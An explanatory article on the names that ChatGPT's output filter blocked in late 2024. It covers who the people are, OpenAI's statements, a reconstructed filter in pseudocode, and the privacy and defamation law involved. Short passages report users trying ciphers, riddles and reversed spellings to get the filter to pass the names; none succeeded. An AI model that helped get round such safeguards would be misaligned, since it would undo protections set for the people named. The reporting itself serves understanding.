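# ChatGPT's blocked names and the people who share them

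## The names that stopped ChatGPT in late 2024

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a language model, a program that writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. When the prediction goes wrong, the result can be a false statement in the same assured tone as a true one. This is called a confabulation, or more popularly a hallucination. Some of ChatGPT's early confabulations were about real people, a few of whom complained.

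In the last week of November 2024, users noticed that when ChatGPT came to the name David Mayer, its reply stopped and an error message replaced it. Within days they had found five more names that did the same: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Each was under a name block, a rule that stops the chatbot's reply whenever a listed name appears, no matter which person is meant. OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer at the start of December and left the other five in place.

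Most accounts assume that each block was meant to shield one person, the protected person, from false or unwanted statements. The block also affected everyone else with the same name, the namesakes, who had not asked for it. The evidence for this assumption is much stronger for some of the six names than for others.

### A week of error messages

Someone on Reddit asked about David Mayer on 26 November, according to Benj Edwards's Ars Technica article *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The story spread on 30 November, when Justine Moore wrote on X that ChatGPT would not produce the name and that people had tried ciphers, riddles and tricks without success. NDTV reprinted her post. *Incident 855* in the AI Incident Database gives 30 November as the date of the incident.

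When a user typed "Who is David Mayer?", ChatGPT began an answer, stopped partway, and replaced the text with "I'm unable to produce a response," according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, from the technology news site 404 Media, reported that the name had this effect anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a long conversation, and that the chat then ended. Spelling the name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it did not avoid the problem. Edwards attributed this behavior to a hard-coded filter that acts on the model's output before the user receives it.

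404 Media had found that Zittrain's and Turley's names also stopped ChatGPT, and people on Reddit and other social media, working loosely together, found the rest. By then the David Mayer block was already ending. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, found it gone on Monday 2 December. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the name was working by Tuesday. Oddly, OpenAI told The Guardian that same Tuesday that it was still working on a fix.

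At least some of the blocks existed well before the public found out about them in late November 2024. Ars Technica's staff had run into the one on Brian Hood in mid-2023, about a year and a half earlier. Turley wrote in December 2024 that searches for his name had produced errors for more than a year, and Zittrain said he had noticed the block on his own name a while before. Nobody outside OpenAI has established when the block on David Mayer began.

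### Who the names belong to

Brian Hood's case is the best documented. He was mayor of Hepburn Shire, north of Melbourne, and had earlier worked for a banknote-printing subsidiary of Australia's central bank, where he reported a foreign bribery scheme to the authorities. ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the culprits. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) lists the false details: three counts of conspiracy to bribe officials in Indonesia and Malaysia, one count of false accounting, a guilty plea in 2012 and a prison sentence of two years and three months. Voters told Hood about the claims, and in late March 2023 his lawyers wrote to OpenAI, giving it 28 days to fix the errors or face a defamation suit, as Prakash (2023) reported in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*.

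Accounts of what followed differ. Ars Technica reports that the matter ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within Hood's deadline. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* says that OpenAI rejected the defamation claim and that prompts about Hood then led to an error message. Both could be true, since OpenAI could have denied liability and still filtered the statements. Some reports also mention a lawsuit, while others mention only a threat, but all of them support the claim that lawyers sent a letter. The timing suggests a link between the threat and the error, since a Techdirt reader was already pointing out about a month after the threat that ChatGPT failed on Hood's name.

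Jonathan Turley is a law professor at George Washington University and a legal commentator on Fox News. ChatGPT generated a false claim of sexual harassment against him, set on a 2018 trip to Alaska with law students, when he was supposedly on the faculty of Georgetown Law. *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) reports that nobody had made such a claim, the trip never took place, he had never taught at Georgetown, and the Washington Post article ChatGPT cited did not exist. The Post investigated and found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation.

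Turley wrote about this in April 2023, within weeks of Hood's letter, but he did not sue. He assumed that OpenAI would correct the error, and he told 404 Media that the company had never contacted him. If OpenAI blocked his name in response to his published complaint, it did so without any reported legal demand from him.

Guido Scorza's case has less to do with falsehood. He is an Italian attorney who, according to The Wall Street Journal, regularly tests data-protection rules using himself as the example. He also sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters. In 2023 he explained on X how to use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, to have ChatGPT's data about oneself deleted. Techdirt concludes that OpenAI answered a legal request from Scorza to erase his personal data by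 putting his name on a list. That is a reasonable guess, but nothing public shows how OpenAI handled a request from him.

It is not known why ChatGPT blocked the name of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies how the internet is governed. He has lectured on the "right to be forgotten", the European rule under which people can have certain search results about themselves removed, so it seemed possible that he had invoked it against OpenAI. He wrote on X that he had not asked for any exclusion, and he told The New York Times, for *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), that he did not know why it happened. Some commentators wondered whether the reason was his criticism of how companies build AI agents, which he made in an Atlantic article and a forthcoming book. There is no evidence for this, and ChatGPT does not block the names of many other people who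 criticise OpenAI.

No report has identified a complaint, a request or a false story involving David Faber, an anchor at the business channel CNBC. Techdirt suggested that the cause might be another erasure request, but acknowledged that nobody seemed to know.

People suggested several candidates for the David Mayer whose name ChatGPT blocked. Users on Reddit's conspiracy forum settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, who told The Guardian that he had not requested the block. The Wall Street Journal pointed out that ChatGPT had answered questions about "David de Rothschild" without difficulty. Others proposed a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023 and whose name a Chechen militant on a terror watch list had used as an alias. OpenAI would not tell The New York Times whether the block was related to the historian's case. OpenAI called the block a mistake, so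 it is quite possible that it was not meant to protect anyone.

Several attempts to find one rule behind the list have failed. The AI Incident Database filed the case under names "linked to defamation lawsuits", but of the six only Hood is known to have threatened one. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had embezzled money, yet his name worked normally when Ars Technica tried it. Reporters noticed that The New York Times cites work by Turley and Zittrain in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but when they tried the names of other writers cited there, they got no errors. Turley's theory was that ChatGPT had produced false stories about everyone on the list. That fits Hood and Turley, but no such stories about Faber or Zittrain have surfaced.

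The list of six also included only the names that volunteers happened to find. The American cartoonist Ted Rall reported a seventh, his own, in *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT*, a column that had drawn a reader's reply by 7 February 2025. ChatGPT had invented a reporting trip he made to Uganda and a feud, including accusations of plagiarism, with a fellow cartoonist who is in fact his best friend. Rall described these errors in a 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, headlined with a question about suing for libel. His name later produced the same error message as the others. The sequence is close to Turley's: invented claims, a public complaint, no reported suit, then a block. This account relies on Rall's own testing, though, and OpenAI didn't answer him either when he asked for an explanation.

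### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI publicly explained the blocked names in only a few sentences. Metin Parlak, a spokesman, first said that ChatGPT might sometimes not provide "certain information about people to protect their privacy". He told The New York Times that the company did not comment on individual cases.

OpenAI later commented on the name David Mayer specifically. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and wrongly kept it out of responses, a statement Ars Technica added to its article on 3 December. It told The New York Times that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. The company declined to discuss the circumstances.

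This is enough to conclude that OpenAI had a tool that could mark a name and keep it out of ChatGPT's replies, that privacy was at least one of its purposes, and that it marked David Mayer's name by mistake. The company confirmed nothing about Hood, Turley, Zittrain, Faber or Scorza, including whether the same tool blocked their names.

OpenAI called one block a mistake and removed it within days, but left the other five in place, though the press had listed them in the same articles. People inferred that those five were deliberate. That seems likely, but it rests on what OpenAI left unchanged, and it doesn't explain why any particular name was blocked. The word "mistakenly" is also vague. It could mean that software picked out a name no one had submitted, that an employee made an error, or that the tool applied a real request too broadly.

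OpenAI's explanation also differed from the one most reporters preferred. The company cited privacy, but Hood and Turley had complained of defamation. They objected to invented facts, whereas privacy complaints usually concern true ones. The two overlap in European law, which also gives people rights over inaccurate personal data, so a tool for "privacy protection" may have served for both kinds of complaint, though OpenAI has not said whether it did.

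Some journalists asked ChatGPT for an explanation. Once it could write "David Mayer" again, its reply to The New York Times was that it was not sure what had happened. For The Independent, it generated a list of possible causes that included privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets. These answers are not evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any information about the real cause, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT had access to OpenAI's list or the reasons behind it.

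### Edwards, Masnick and "we know why"

Two of the writers who covered the blocked names had a minor disagreement over whether anyone outside OpenAI knows the cause. Edwards claimed in his Ars Technica headline that the cause was known, and he argued from the oldest case. Hood threatened OpenAI over a confabulation, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter the false statements, and by the middle of that year ChatGPT stopped when it came to his name. Edwards concluded that the filter began as a defence against confabulations about people, and that the other names were probably there because of similar complaints.

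Masnick wrote in Techdirt that Edwards "falsely claims" to know why these names were on the list and that Edwards's article offered much the same speculation as everyone else's. Edwards replied in the comments that the names stop ChatGPT because someone added them to a hard-coded filter, which dates from the settlement with Hood and is meant to prevent false statements about people. He added that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed the account.

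Edwards and Masnick were to some extent answering different questions. Edwards had good evidence that a chat stops because a filter halts it, and a decent circumstantial case for how the first known name got onto the filter. Masnick was asking why these particular people were on it, and on that question Edwards's article had weaker evidence than its headline implied. The text was more careful, using "possibly" for the date of the first filter and "likely" for the reason the other names were on it. It doesn't explain why Zittrain and Faber were included.

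Edwards's point about OpenAI's silence adds little. The company had a stated policy of not discussing individual cases and had not answered Ars Technica's request for comment, so it would presumably have stayed silent whether he was right or wrong. But Masnick's "falsely" was also too strong, since he had no evidence that Edwards's explanation was untrue. Masnick's own headline described the blocks as a way "to Avoid Nuisance Threats", which is also a claim about motive that OpenAI had not confirmed. That claim fits poorly with Zittrain, who by Masnick's own account had threatened nobody.

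Academics consulted by the newspapers did not know why the names were blocked either. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University told The New York Times that legal risk from hallucinations might be a factor in some of the blocks. Celia Lam, who studies media at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, told The Wall Street Journal that she saw no intention behind the David Mayer block.

On the public evidence, the legal threat is a strong explanation for the block on Hood's name. A published complaint plausibly explains the block on Turley's and, if his report is right, Rall's. A data-protection request plausibly explains Scorza's. The blocks on Zittrain's and Faber's names remain unexplained, so attributing all the blocks to a single motive requires guessing about those two.

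### The blocks after December 2024

On 3 December 2024, all five remaining names still failed when The Independent tried them. Shibu (2024) reported the same day in the magazine Entrepreneur that Faber, Hood and Turley failed. The New York Times found that four of the names still failed (it did not mention Scorza) in a report that Deccan Herald (2024) reprinted on 7 December. Turley wrote in his column of 16 December that his name was still blocked and that ChatGPT reportedly would not produce David Mayer's name either. The claim about Mayer was two weeks out of date, and a reader pasted a ChatGPT biography of Mayer, the historian, below the column.

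The evidence from 2025 covers only two people. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, published a test of Turley's name on 25 April. Its staff asked ChatGPT several times who he was and got the familiar error message each time, but ChatGPT fully answered a question about Nina Jankowicz, a former US official with whom he had publicly clashed. The group took this as a sign of political bias, but one pair of names cannot show that, particularly when the list also included an Australian mayor and an Italian data-protection official. The observation itself is simple and agrees with the earlier tests. Rall wrote in a second column that year, *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, that his name still produced the error and that OpenAI had again not replied.

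No public test of any of these names appears to be dated later than April 2025, and none for Hood, Zittrain, Faber or Scorza later than December 2024. OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether it removed or kept the blocks. Whether any of them still operated in 2026 is unknown. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could test a name in a few seconds, but a normal answer would not show when the block ended or why it had existed.

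## How the filter detected a name and ended the reply

OpenAI has not published a description of the filter, so outsiders inferred how it worked from what they saw on their screens. Their reports agree well enough to reconstruct the process, though a few details are guesses.

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. ChatGPT streams its replies, showing each piece on the user's screen while the model is still producing the rest. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, a guide for software developers, warns that streaming makes moderation harder because part of a reply can be more difficult to evaluate than the whole.

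A string match tests whether text contains a given sequence of characters. Once a listed name has appeared, nothing the model writes afterwards can change the result, so the software can end the reply immediately. A check that depends on meaning can misjudge an unfinished sentence, because the last few words can turn an accusation into a denial.

When the filter matched a name, it replaced the reply with the error message and ended the chat. Entrepreneur reported that the only option left was to regenerate the response, which produced the same error.

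The following pseudocode is a reconstruction from this behavior, not OpenAI's code:

```
reply = ""
while the model has more to write:
    piece = next piece of text from the model
    reply = reply + piece
    if reply contains any name on the list:
        stop the model
        remove the reply from the screen
        show "I'm unable to produce a response"
        accept no further messages in this chat
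        exit
    show piece on the screen
```

The check has to read the whole reply so far, because a first name and a surname normally arrive in separate tokens. It may run just before each new piece of text reaches the screen, but this is a guess. Ars Technica described a filter that acts before the user receives the output, while The Wall Street Journal described text that had already appeared and then vanished. Both accounts can be right if the start of the reply reached the screen and the software held back only the piece that completed the name.

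Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, documents its own filters, which can check text before or after users see it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default mode in which the service collects a chunk of text, checks it, and releases it only if it passes. In the asynchronous mode, the service releases text immediately while the filter runs in parallel, and the filter's warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. Microsoft advises developers who choose this mode to have their application remove flagged text that users have already seen.

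ChatGPT's vanishing replies look like the asynchronous mode, but they don't prove that ChatGPT worked that way. An application can clear the screen in either mode, and there is no evidence that ChatGPT used Microsoft's software. It would help to know whether the full name ever appeared briefly before the error, but the news reports don't mention it.

### Evidence that the filter was outside the model

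An output filter is software outside the language model that checks the model's text before or while the user sees it. The main alternative explanation is that the model itself avoided the names, either because OpenAI had trained it to or because ChatGPT's hidden instructions required it.

The deleted text is the strongest evidence against this alternative. A language model can only add tokens to a reply, so some other part of ChatGPT must have removed the words from the screen and closed the chat to new messages.

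A model that has learned to avoid discussing a person also behaves differently from a name filter. *Learning to Refuse* (2024), a paper on training models to protect individuals' privacy, lists dozens of polite refusals, most of them some version of "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide any information about" followed by the person's name. Such an apology would itself have set off the filter because it contains the name.

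Ars Technica found that the names had no effect outside ChatGPT, either in OpenAI's API, through which developers send text to its models, or in the Playground, its website for developer testing. In *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a thread Meigo started on OpenAI's user forum, a participant reported trying four OpenAI models through other companies' interfaces without getting the error.

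These tests are good evidence against a fault in the models themselves. They are weaker evidence against hidden instructions, which would also have been missing when someone reached the model by another route. But hidden instructions can't explain the deleted text either. OpenAI said a tool had kept the name David Mayer from "appearing in responses", which also fits an output filter.

One person in the forum thread wrote that ChatGPT sometimes did respond, which conflicts with Ars Technica's finding that the names broke the chat consistently. A separate filter could still miss a name occasionally. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that when its filter is down or too slow, the service returns the model's text unchecked. It is unknown whether anything similar happened at OpenAI.

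Felton (2024), in *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"*, found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer" normally but failed on "David Mayer". This fits a filter that compared characters better than one that judged what a passage was about, which would probably tolerate a misspelling. The test is weak evidence of where the check ran, because a model can also tell the two spellings apart.

The exact form of the comparison is uncertain. In *Solved*, a post on a software company's blog, Sewell (2024) claimed that ChatGPT's code used regular expressions, patterns that can match one string or many. Sewell showed no code from OpenAI, and also claimed that the people on the list had tried to sue OpenAI, which is wrong for at least Turley and Zittrain. A regular expression that covers only one spelling gives the same results as a plain string, so tests like Felton's can't distinguish the two.

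### Prompts and replies

404 Media found that a listed name anywhere in a prompt caused the error. This seems to conflict with an output filter, which does not check what the user types. The AI Incident Database also describes the filters as "blocking prompts".

Zittrain wrote in The Atlantic, in a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reproduces, that ChatGPT breaks down on "a question for which my name is the answer". Such a question need not contain his name, so a check on prompts alone would not have caught it. The reply stopped when the model was about to write the name.

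The reports are consistent with each other because a reply about a person nearly always repeats the person's name. A prompt containing "Jonathan Zittrain" was likely to produce a reply containing the same name, so to the user it would look as though the prompt had caused the error.

Some of the tests suggest that the filter checked ChatGPT's reply rather than the user's prompt. ChatGPT began to answer "Who is David Mayer?" before the error appeared, whereas a check on the prompt should have stopped it before the first word. The error also appeared in 404 Media's test with the name spelled backwards, where the reply would have contained the name in its normal spelling but the prompt did not. It appeared again when the name was only in an image that someone else had supplied, so a search of the typed text would not have found it.

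OpenAI may have checked prompts as well. Azure customers can apply a list of forbidden terms to prompts or to the model's replies, according to Microsoft's guide to block lists. However, 404 Media's article gives no example of an error on a reply that would have left the name out, and only a case like that would suggest a separate check on prompts.

### The glitch-token theory

Some users suspected that the blocked names were glitch tokens, a known fault in language models. A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a model processes it. A glitch token is one that hardly ever occurs in the training text, so the model has little chance to learn what to do with it. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, of the research group SERI-MATS, found a cluster of glitch tokens in early 2023, and several were Reddit usernames.

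When users asked ChatGPT to repeat one of these strings, it answered with evasions, insults, odd jokes or a different word, according to Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*. Landymore, in *Entering These “Unspeakable” Words Breaks ChatGPT*, also described bizarre replies and substituted words. The model kept writing in all these cases, whereas the blocked names produced a fixed error message and no reply.

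The names are also unlikely to be glitch tokens. A glitch token is a single rare unit, but "David Mayer" is two words, which most tokenizers would split. Neither word is rare, and many web pages contain the full name.

By late 2024, ChatGPT had replaced its 2023 tokenizer with a newer one, which could have had its own glitch tokens. But glitch tokens would be a fault in the model, so the API should have had the same problem. They also wouldn't explain how OpenAI could fix one name within days and leave five others blocked.

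### Akhmed Chatayev and his alias

A forum user's experiment illustrates how the filter matched the characters in a name rather than the person it referred to. The user asked ChatGPT about Akhmed Chatayev, a Chechen militant who had used "David Mayer" as an alias and who some people thought was the reason for the block. ChatGPT answered, repeating his real name without triggering an error. When the user then asked about his aliases, the reply began but ended in an error message. A second attempt produced a longer answer, which also broke off.

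The second reply probably stopped because it had reached the alias "David Mayer". A filter meant to keep ChatGPT from discussing Chatayev should have stopped the first answer, which was entirely about him. A string match would have allowed that answer and stopped the second, also about him, at the alias. If OpenAI had listed the name to protect a different David Mayer, the second halt was a false positive, because the reply was not about the person the block was meant to protect.

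This is one person's observation. Another user in the same discussion said ChatGPT had recently cut off an unrelated answer about a poem, then given it in full after a refresh. An ordinary interruption could have caused part of what the first user saw. The string-match explanation is still more likely, because other users had found that the alias alone stopped ChatGPT.

### Three separate design choices

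A name filter involves three decisions that a company can change separately: what counts as a match, where in the system the check runs, and what the software does when it finds a match. Accounts of "the filter" often treat these as a single decision.

AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, also used a filter outside the model. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) examined the game's source code and found that it checked the model's output for profanity unless the player turned the filter off. The filter looked for words on a list, as ChatGPT's apparently did, but it replaced each listed word with asterisks and kept the rest of the text instead of ending the reply.

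Azure's filters vary in all three respects. Its block lists match exact terms or regular expressions. Its main filters are classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories such as hate or violence and rate its severity. Approved customers can also have the classifiers label text without blocking it.

| System | What it matches | Where the check sits | What happens on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
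| ChatGPT name block (reconstructed) | A listed name, apparently letter for letter | On the model's output | The reply disappears, an error replaces it and the chat ends |
| AI Dungeon profanity filter | A listed word | On the model's output | Asterisks replace the word |
| Azure block list for prompts | A listed term or pattern | On the user's prompt | The request returns an error |
| Azure block list for replies | A listed term or pattern | On the model's output | The reply is cut off |
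| Azure classifiers, label only | A category of harmful content | On prompts and output | The text passes with a label |

The first decision determined whom the block affected. A rule that matches only the characters of a name affects everyone who shares it, wherever the check runs. Telling those people apart requires a filter that uses context. The third decision determined how much the user lost with each match. With AI Dungeon's method, ChatGPT would have hidden two words and delivered the rest of the reply. Users would have kept their chats, but this might not have satisfied Hood or Turley, because a false story can still make clear whom it is about without the name.

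## Why OpenAI blocked the whole name instead of the false statement

The block on Brian Hood's name kept ChatGPT from telling the true bribery story as well as the false one. OpenAI has never explained why it chose such a broad rule. The likely reasons can be inferred from how language models work, what the company told other people who complained, and the legal risks it faced.

### Why there is no record to correct

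In an ordinary database, a person's birth date occupies one field of one record. An employee can change it there, and every later search will return the new date. A language model has no such field. Its parameters, numbers adjusted during training, determine how likely each possible next token is after the text so far. In its ChatGPT taskforce's report, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, described language models as learning "probability relationships" from vast amounts of data.

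A single training text slightly changes a great many of a model's parameters, and other texts then change the same parameters again. In its guide for AI developers, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, concludes that a company therefore usually cannot find everything a model has memorised about one person unless that person supplies more information.

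OpenAI's training text is also hard to search. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used in training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that it does not link its training text to particular identities and has no index like a search engine's. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but did not find this person's. An email address normally belongs to one person, whereas a search for a name would also return passages about other people with the same name and miss passages that describe someone without naming them.

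Even a perfect search might find nothing to delete, because a model can invent a statement that appears in none of its training texts. OpenAI could not have removed the Washington Post article that ChatGPT cited against Jonathan Turley, because the article did not exist. In Hood's case, the error may have come from accurate articles that mentioned him alongside a bribery scandal, and deleting them would have removed the evidence that he had reported the bribery.

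OpenAI could retrain the model on different text, which the CNIL considers the most effective way to erase or correct personal data. But retraining is very expensive, and a model that generated a false story about someone might generate another one after retraining.

### Why a name block is quick and easy to check

Blocking a name takes none of this work. Someone adds the name to a list and the filter blocks it, with no change to the model. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that this may be the cheapest way for AI companies to avoid nuisance legal threats, although he did not think they could keep it up as complaints grew.

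Legal deadlines also favor a quick fix. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request about personal data, with up to two more for complicated cases. The CNIL accepts that retraining may take longer and suggests using filters until the next training run.

The person who complained can also check a name block much more easily than a correction. They type the name once and see an error message. Suppose instead that ChatGPT tells a false story about them in one of every 50 replies, and that OpenAI tries to correct this but fails. If they ask ten times, there is about an 82 percent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) that none of the replies will include the story. They would need to ask about 150 questions to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent, and a differently worded question might still bring it back.

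These advantages better explain why OpenAI might have started with a name block than why it kept one. The block on Hood's name lasted well over a year. A quick fix can become permanent if nobody has a strong reason to replace it. A reader of Techdirt compared the blocks to Google's response when its photo software labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Google removed the label and, by the reader's account, still had no better solution years later.

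### A wrong birth date

The clearest account of how OpenAI saw its options comes from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna that brings complaints under the GDPR and was co-founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. On 29 April 2024, noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed that he was the public figure, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

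ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birth date for Schrems, so he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused because it had no way to correct the date. The company said it could filter or block data on prompts such as his name, but only by blocking all information about him. The German privacy website datenschutz notizen summarised the complaint as saying that OpenAI could not isolate the false date without affecting other data.

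Both accounts rely on noyb's version of the correspondence, and noyb was a party to the dispute. But they fit what users discovered seven months later. If noyb reported the reply correctly, OpenAI was telling people about a filter triggered by names before the public noticed one. Schrems's name was not among the names users found blocked.

OpenAI's reply described a limit of its existing filter, which looked only for a name and so could not separate a birth date from the rest of an answer. But even simple text matching can be narrower, for example by blocking an answer only when the name appears near a date of birth. This would miss some phrasings and sometimes block answers it shouldn't, such as one that gives someone else's birthday, but it would still let ChatGPT discuss Schrems's legal work. OpenAI's reply therefore does not show that the company had to choose between a wrong date and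 no information at all.

Hood's case is harder because a true account of the banknote scandal would contain his name and the word "bribery", just as the false one did. A filter would have to identify who did what to separate the two, and text matching can't do that.

noyb also understated the cost of blocking by name, which would have affected Schrems's namesakes as well as him.

The complaint has moved slowly. The Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024 and decided in September that it did not have sole jurisdiction, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The commission handles many such cases because OpenAI's main European establishment is in Dublin. A case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still showed the complaint as pending in autumn 2026.

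### A false murder story

noyb's second complaint concerned a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a sentence of 21 years in prison. None of this had happened. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), the story did get his home town and the number of his sons right, and the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template answer.

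On 20 March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model (train it further) to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine and asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data during the investigation. OpenAI could perhaps have met that last request by blocking his name until the case ended, but noyb did not ask for a permanent block.

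By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when someone asked about a person. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. In its formal complaint, noyb said only that web search might make the false story less likely. noyb did not report a block on his name, so a general change to the product seems to have stopped the false statements, as the name blocks did for Hood and Turley, while still letting ChatGPT discuss him. This is only one case, and noyb warned that the model itself might still contain the false information.

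The Irish regulator now leads this case too, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real control over the model. In late 2026, noyb's case page still listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. So neither complaint has produced a decision on whether blocking a name is an acceptable response.

### Accuracy and erasure under the GDPR

noyb based both complaints on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have false data about themselves corrected, and Article 17 allows them to demand its deletion in certain circumstances.

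OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The EDPB's taskforce found that such warnings are not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule, according to Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*. OpenAI therefore had a reason in Europe to do more about a false statement than warn users.

OpenAI faced this pressure at about the same time as Hood's threat. Italy's regulator temporarily restricted ChatGPT's data processing in March 2023. It also pressed OpenAI to let people correct or delete their data, as reported in ITPro's *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand*.

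The right to erasure has limits. In an example from the CNIL, a company may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a language model that correctly describes what public figures do, because retraining would cost so much. A person has a stronger case when the model wrongly attributes a crime to them, because the harm is greater. By this standard, Hood, Turley and Holmen had good reason to expect OpenAI to act, while Schrems, whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong, had a weaker case.

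The CNIL also says a company may use filters when retraining would be disproportionate, provided it can show that people cannot get around them. It recommends general rules over a "blacklist" of people who have exercised their rights. The rules would detect personal data in a reply and replace it with pseudonyms when the system doesn't need to produce it. This approach suits a specialised tool better than ChatGPT, which people often use to ask about public figures.

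Where general rules don't work, the CNIL advises companies to consider a blacklist, but to keep it secure and check how it affects the system's output. One of its concerns is that a filter could reveal who objected, because someone could compare the system's replies about different people and notice whose were unusual. ChatGPT made this easy, because anyone who typed a blocked name got an error message.

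ChatGPT's filter also did poorly on robustness. It did not cover OpenAI's API, so a developer could still have received the false statements that it kept from ChatGPT's users. The CNIL published this guidance in January 2026, so OpenAI could not have followed it in 2023. It is advice for developers in general and does not include a ruling on ChatGPT's name list.

### Defamation after a complaint

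Defamation law gives a company another reason to act once someone has told it about a falsehood. In the United States, a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Until someone complains, OpenAI can plausibly say it did not know what ChatGPT would write about them, but that is harder to say after a letter like the one from Hood's lawyers.

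The lawsuit by the radio host Mark Walters tested part of this question. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely said Walters was accused of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). In January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case, as Brown and Hummel reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (2024). OpenAI still did not know whether it could lose such a case when users found the blocked names that November.

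OpenAI won on 19 May 2025 (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, 2025). The judge decided that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong, and he admitted that he had not believed it (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025). She also found that Walters, as a public figure, could not prove actual malice (Mealey's, *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him*, 2025).

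This ruling is of limited help to OpenAI. Another reader might believe a false story despite the warnings, and a private person like Holmen would not normally have to prove actual malice in an American court. Someone who had already told OpenAI about the falsehood would have better evidence of what the company knew. A Georgia trial court's decision would not have settled Hood's case in Australia.

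Legal risk is also not a complete explanation of the blocks, since Walters's own name still worked in ChatGPT while he was suing.

German law has addressed notice more directly. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which Google's autocomplete had suggested negative words next to a man's name. The court held Google responsible for the suggestions because the company controlled how its software made them, according to datenschutz notizen. Google did not have to filter suggestions in advance, but it did have to correct the ones it knew to be false. Sandra Wachter and her colleagues have cited the case as a precedent for language models. If courts accept the comparison, a complaint would oblige OpenAI to deal with the false association it described, which is much less than removing the name.

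### noyb, Masnick and OpenAI

noyb takes the strictest view of what a company should do. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that a system which cannot produce accurate results about people should not generate data about them at all. Taken literally, this would stop ChatGPT from discussing anyone, which is far wider than a list of six names. noyb's actual requests were narrower, since it wanted accurate information about Schrems and Holmen. The appeal of its view is that the cost of errors falls on the company that makes the product, while the people it describes never agreed to take part.

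noyb also rejects blocking as a solution. Another of its lawyers, Kleanthi Sardeli, argued that companies cannot just hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally. The CNIL disagrees to some extent, because it accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate. This matters a great deal for name blocks. If noyb is right, no block can satisfy the GDPR, however wide it is. If the CNIL is right, a block can be enough, but the company has to show that it works.

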